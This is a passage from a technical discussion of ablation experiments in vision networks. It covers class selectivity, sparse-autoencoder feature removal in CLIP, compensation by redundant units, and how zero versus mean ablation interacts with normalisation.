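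Removing the 20 units for ski resorts barely lowers overall accuracy, and most of that loss is in other classes. If false alarms stay rare, the drop in informedness from 0.63 to 0.07 means that the network goes from recognising about 63% of ski resorts to about 7%, a loss of 56 percentage points for that class. The overall drop of 0.7 points corresponds to about 256 points summed over all classes, so ski resorts account for only about a fifth of it. This is unsurprising, as many other scenes contain snow or trees.

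Zhou and colleagues had earlier compared such groups with random ones. In AlexNet, removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of the same size made almost no difference. The researchers seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same pictures, which would inflate the figures somewhat but is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

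### Units that matter to many classes

For each unit, Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units in the top four for more classes matched human concepts better, as measured by IoU, than units in the top four for one class or none.

The prediction therefore need not hold in reverse, since a unit that many classes need may not be generic. A snow unit could matter to ski slopes, igloos and glaciers and still have a clear meaning. "Many" can also be a small share of the classes. Selecting four important units for each of 365 classes gives 1,460 selections, or about 2.9 per unit, so a unit can be important to more classes than most units are and still be irrelevant to nearly all of them.

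Concept size may explain part of the relationship. A high IoU is harder to reach for a narrow concept that covers few pixels, and such a concept may also appear in few kinds of scene.

Which classes become harder to recognize is more informative than how many. If removing a unit harms recognition of 20 kinds of scene and nearly all of them contain snow, the unit is probably concept-specific. If the 20 scenes have nothing in common, a generic role becomes more likely.

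### Lowering selectivity during training

A removal experiment starts from a network that learned to work with the unit in place. It can show that the trained network relies on a selective unit, but not that the network needed to develop selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what networks learned. They added a term to the usual classification loss $L$,

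$$L'=L-\alpha\,\bar S ,$$

where $\bar S$ is the mean selectivity of the units, averaged within each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it.

The main experiment used ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 training runs for each setting. Without the extra term, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.6%. At $\alpha=-1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At $\alpha=-3$, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, so some selectivity seems useful.

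A selectivity of 0.12 means that a unit's average response to the other classes is 79% of its response to its best class. A network can evidently do well with units this broad. Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at $\alpha=5$.

The network might have kept its selectivity in combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. The maximum they found also fell as the penalty on selectivity grew, although it changed little in the last two convolutional layers. Some class information probably has to remain easy to read out just before the classifier.

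These results are consistent with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found, because an ordinary AlexNet may depend on its bed unit even though another network could learn to recognise bedrooms without one. The results concern class selectivity in convolutional networks, and leave open whether networks need units for shared properties such as fur or wheels.

### Removing sparse features

For vision transformers, much of the evidence comes from sparse features. Lim and colleagues passed CLIP's activations through their autoencoder, set chosen features to zero, and ran the rest of the network on the reconstruction. The original network classified 68.25% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Using the autoencoder with all features kept lowered accuracy by 3.4 points to 64.82%, which is the right baseline for the removals. With all features off, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

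They then switched off the features most often active in each class, which sharply lowered accuracy. As controls, they switched off the same number of random features, or the same number of features most often active over the whole dataset. These controls had little effect until the number of features became large.

The random control is weak because it removes almost nothing. Only about 149 of the 49,152 features are active on a token, so a random set of 100 contains, on average, 0.3 active features. A fair control removes random units from the same layer that are similar to the tested units in activation frequency, activation strength and size of outgoing weights. The outgoing weights matter because they determine how far an activation can affect the next layer. Repeating the draw, say 100 times, shows how much damage removing such a group usually does.

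The dataset-wide features are a better control because they are often active. A feature that is frequent everywhere can also be among the most frequent in each class, so the extra damage must come from features found only on the class lists. This supports the prediction that class-related features matter more than generic ones for recognising a class.

For each picture, the researchers apparently switched off the features of its own class, so the experiment does not show whether removing the dog features would also lower accuracy on buses. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the class features, and accuracy rose as they kept more. In that test they chose the features using the correct answer, so the choice itself may partly reveal the answer to the network.

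*SALVE* reports how suppressing a feature affects other classes in ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. Suppressing the main feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to near zero but barely affected the nine other classes. This was an easy test, however, because there were only ten classes and they were dissimilar. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the side effects were larger, though still limited.

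The method also differs from removing a feature outright. It shrinks the classifier's weights on every entry the feature contributes to, so it can weaken other features that use the same entries, even on pictures where the target feature is inactive.

Other features can have much smaller effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features, one at a time, in an aircraft classifier. The correct class's score before the softmax fell by 0.098 on average, compared with almost nothing for random features. The probability of the correct class fell by less than 0.001, probably because the classifier was already nearly certain. No prediction changed, so counting only changed predictions would have missed the effect. The study concludes that the evidence for each class is spread over several features and locations.

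### Other units may compensate

A small drop in performance after removing a unit does not prove that the unit's information is unimportant. If a network has two dog units and needs only one of them to recognize dogs, removing one changes nothing, but removing both may severely impair its ability to recognize dogs.

*SALVE* contains a likely example. One feature in its ResNet-18 responds to towers, so it is active on both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches. The suggested reason is that the network can also recognise churches from other features, such as steeples and stained glass. One could test this by suppressing those features as well and checking whether accuracy on churches falls.

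Training affects how easily other units can take over from a removed one. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet while switching off a random half of the channels in the last convolutional layer at each step. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class. Without this training, individual units in the same network would have seemed more important.

The usual remedy is to remove units in groups. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues in which removing single units agreed with Morcos's original result, but removing progressively larger groups suggested that selectivity was beneficial. The groups may have to be very large. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), perception in a model that describes pictures failed only after 8–26% of the neurons in its vision encoder (roughly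 19,000 to 62,000 of 239,616) were masked. In the component that passes visual information to the language model, masking 0.33–1.63% was enough.

Another option is to measure the effect before later layers can compensate for it. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) set a neuron to zero and measure how much each neuron in the next layer changes. They note that a neuron can strongly influence another with an unrelated meaning, so they keep a connection only if the two neurons also share many of their most activating pictures.

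### When zero is an abnormal value

Setting a unit to zero is a different test for a unit that is usually inactive than for one that is always active. Suppose one unit has the value 10 on 5% of pictures and 0 on the rest, while another varies between 9 and 11. Zero is the first unit's usual value, but the second unit never takes it. Setting the second unit to zero therefore puts the network in a state it did not encounter in training, and the resulting errors may be weak evidence of the unit's ordinary role.

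Replacing the always-on unit with its average avoids this problem. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also examined vision transformers, and found a few enormous activations in a large version of CLIP that hardly change from picture to picture. Setting the two largest to zero significantly lowered ImageNet accuracy, but setting them to their averages had a negligible effect. The network therefore depends on their roughly constant values and makes little use of the variation around them.

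The same study replaced the contents of the register tokens at every layer of DINOv2 with averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points across four model sizes. This fits the earlier experiments on register neurons, where a fixed input to the attention layers made up for setting those neurons to zero.

However, Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing channels with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that many of those channels were usually inactive. The invented unit that is active on 5% of pictures has an average of 0.5, so mean replacement would make it slightly active on the 95% of pictures where it should be off. These small errors add up across many such channels.

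### Damage through normalisation

A strong always-on unit can also harm every class by changing the scale of the other units. Most vision transformers normalise each patch's list of numbers before every attention and feed-forward layer. They subtract the list's mean and divide by its standard deviation,

$$\hat z_i=\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

and then apply learned scales and offsets.

Suppose one of 768 numbers is 100 and the rest are 1 or −1, about half each. The standard deviation is about 3.7. Setting the large number to zero lowers it to about 1, so the other 767 numbers reach the next layer 3.7 times as large as before. Accuracy could then fall for every class even if the removed number carried no information about any of them. Replacing the number with its average instead would leave the scale almost unchanged.

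Convolutional networks with batch normalisation mostly avoid this problem. In normal use they divide by values stored during training, so removing one channel does not rescale the others.

Comparing the two kinds of removal therefore helps identify generic units. The table shows what to expect if the network uses the unit and no other unit compensates.

| Unit removed | Set to zero | Set to its average |
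|---|---|---|
| Class-specific | its class suffers | its class suffers |
| Concept-specific | classes with the property suffer | the same classes suffer |
| Attention-like | many classes suffer | many classes suffer |
| Always-on, nearly constant | many or all classes may suffer | almost no effect |

For an attention-like unit, the average should be a single number for the whole map. A separate average for each position would be highest near the middle, where most subjects are, and could approximate the unit's output on most pictures. None of these experiments removed a unit that had already passed the tests with moved and missing objects, so the third row is still a prediction.
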